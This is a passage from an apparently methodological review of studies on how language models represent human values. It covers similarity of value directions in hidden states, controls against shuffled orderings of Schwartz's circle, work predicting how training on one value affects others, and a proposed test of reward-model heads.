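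His controls also show that similarity depends heavily on the comparison text. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, while directions for six non-moral contrasts, such as tense and sentiment, averaged 0.013. So the moral directions share something, perhaps emotion. But when he compared all the non-moral examples with the same neutral sentences, the similarity of their directions rose to 0.53. A researcher who measured only similarity could mistake this effect of the neutral sentences for a relationship between the concepts. Subtracting the average direction, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, removes much of such a shared component.

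The two studies also appear to disagree about Moral Foundations Theory. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the theory's two groups of foundations, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues found that average similarity was about 0.10 higher between directions within a group than between directions from different groups. Their version of the theory had two foundations in one group and four in the other. There are 15 ways to choose two foundations from six, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.067. Neither study had enough foundations to settle the question.

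### Testing the true order against others

To attribute a result to Schwartz's theory, a researcher needs to show that the theory's order of values works better than other orders. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this with a text classifier that identifies 19 values in sentences. They compared Schwartz's circle with a circle of the same values in random order and with a table of how often people had given each pair of values to the same sentence.

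First, they used each structure in training to penalize mistakes more the farther they were from the correct value. With the true order, the classifier's expected error, measured as distance around the true circle, fell from 0.134 to 0.131. The random order and the table of labels both lowered it more, to 0.127, so the improvement did not depend on Schwartz's order.

Next, they left the trained classifier alone and changed how it combined its predictions. The new procedure made neighbouring values more likely to appear together and opposite values less likely. It changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. The researchers measured incoherence with a cost that is high when mistakes fall on the far side of the circle:

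| Structure | Incoherence | Accuracy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.293 |
| Table of shared labels | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| Random order | 0.563 | 0.294 |
| True order | 0.548 | 0.294 |

Yeste and Rosso conclude that the benefit comes from the true order of the values. But the cost is defined by the true circle, so a procedure that avoids opposites on that circle has a built-in advantage. Accuracy, which does not depend on the order, hardly changed. A fair comparison needs a measure of success that does not depend on the theory being tested.

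The same controls would strengthen the studies of hidden states. A researcher could compare the true order's correlation with those of thousands of shuffled orders, then add a matrix of how often writers mention each pair of values together. If the circle still predicted the network's similarities after a partial correlation removed the effect of co-occurrence, then co-occurrence could not fully explain the match. Neither Han and colleagues nor Abootorabi and colleagues compared the circle with such a matrix.

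### Predicting what training will change

Another test of these directions is whether they predict something that has not happened yet. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues examined how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time, using preference pairs in some runs and example answers in others.

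The researchers measured adherence with 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions. They expressed each improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. If a model chooses the honest action in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on kindness and 70% afterwards, the effect is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

Before this training, they also found a direction for each value from examples of answers that supported or opposed it. The similarity between two values' directions should predict how much training on one affects the other. The best methods based on a model's hidden states reached a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. The highest possible correlation was 0.89, because similarity is symmetric, while training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

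These results are evidence against the simplest version of the word-use explanation, that only the similarity of the values' definitions matters. But a separate text-embedding model predicted much better from example answers than from descriptions. Much of the useful information therefore appears in how people or models write when they act on a value, though a model's own hidden states contain more.

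The directions also helped predict robustness. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on six values, and inserted text that contradicted those values into the versions' answers. Versions trained on values with more similar directions kept to those values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

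None of this tests the circle, because the 66 values have no assigned positions on it. In the closest comparison, the researchers grouped the values in different ways and measured how well each grouping put values with similar training effects together, in standard deviations above random groupings. Four groups built from hidden states scored 2.61, sixteen categories based on theories of human values (including Schwartz's) scored 1.62, and groups based on descriptions scored 0.95. The psychological categories therefore captured some of the pattern, but less than the hidden-state groups did. A direct test would train models on Schwartz's values and check whether the effects decrease with distance round the circle.

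### From a circle to a reward

None of these studies tests a reward model. Christian and colleagues' comparison of agency and communion comes closest, but it concerns only one contrast and uses scores rather than hidden states. The circle is a particularly good candidate for a probe of reward models because it predicts how a linear reward head should treat every value at once. If the direction for value *k* lies in a plane at angle θ*ₖ*, and *w* is the head's weight vector, then

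$$w^{\top}v_k=A\cos(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

The angle θ₀ marks the point on the circle where adding a direction raises the head's score most, and *A* is the size of that increase. These two numbers predict the effects of all 20 directions. Suppose the peak is the direction for caring about the people close to you, and adding it raises the score by one point. Adding the opposite direction, dominance over others, should then lower the score by one point. Tradition and freedom of thought are each five steps from the peak, a quarter of the circle, so adding either should have no effect.

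The formula would hold only approximately, because real value directions do not lie exactly in a plane. At the final hidden state, it also follows from arithmetic once the directions form a circle, so a more informative experiment would add the directions at an earlier layer, measure the changes in score, and check whether the wave fits better with the values in their true order than in shuffled orders. The researcher should repeat the comparison with pairs of ordinary answers that differ in one value, because an added direction can also change the score through fluency or general approval.

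The strength *A* helps to separate representing values from rewarding them. A reward model could inherit a clear circle from its base model, but if its head gave the whole plane almost no weight, its score would hardly depend on where an answer fell on the circle.
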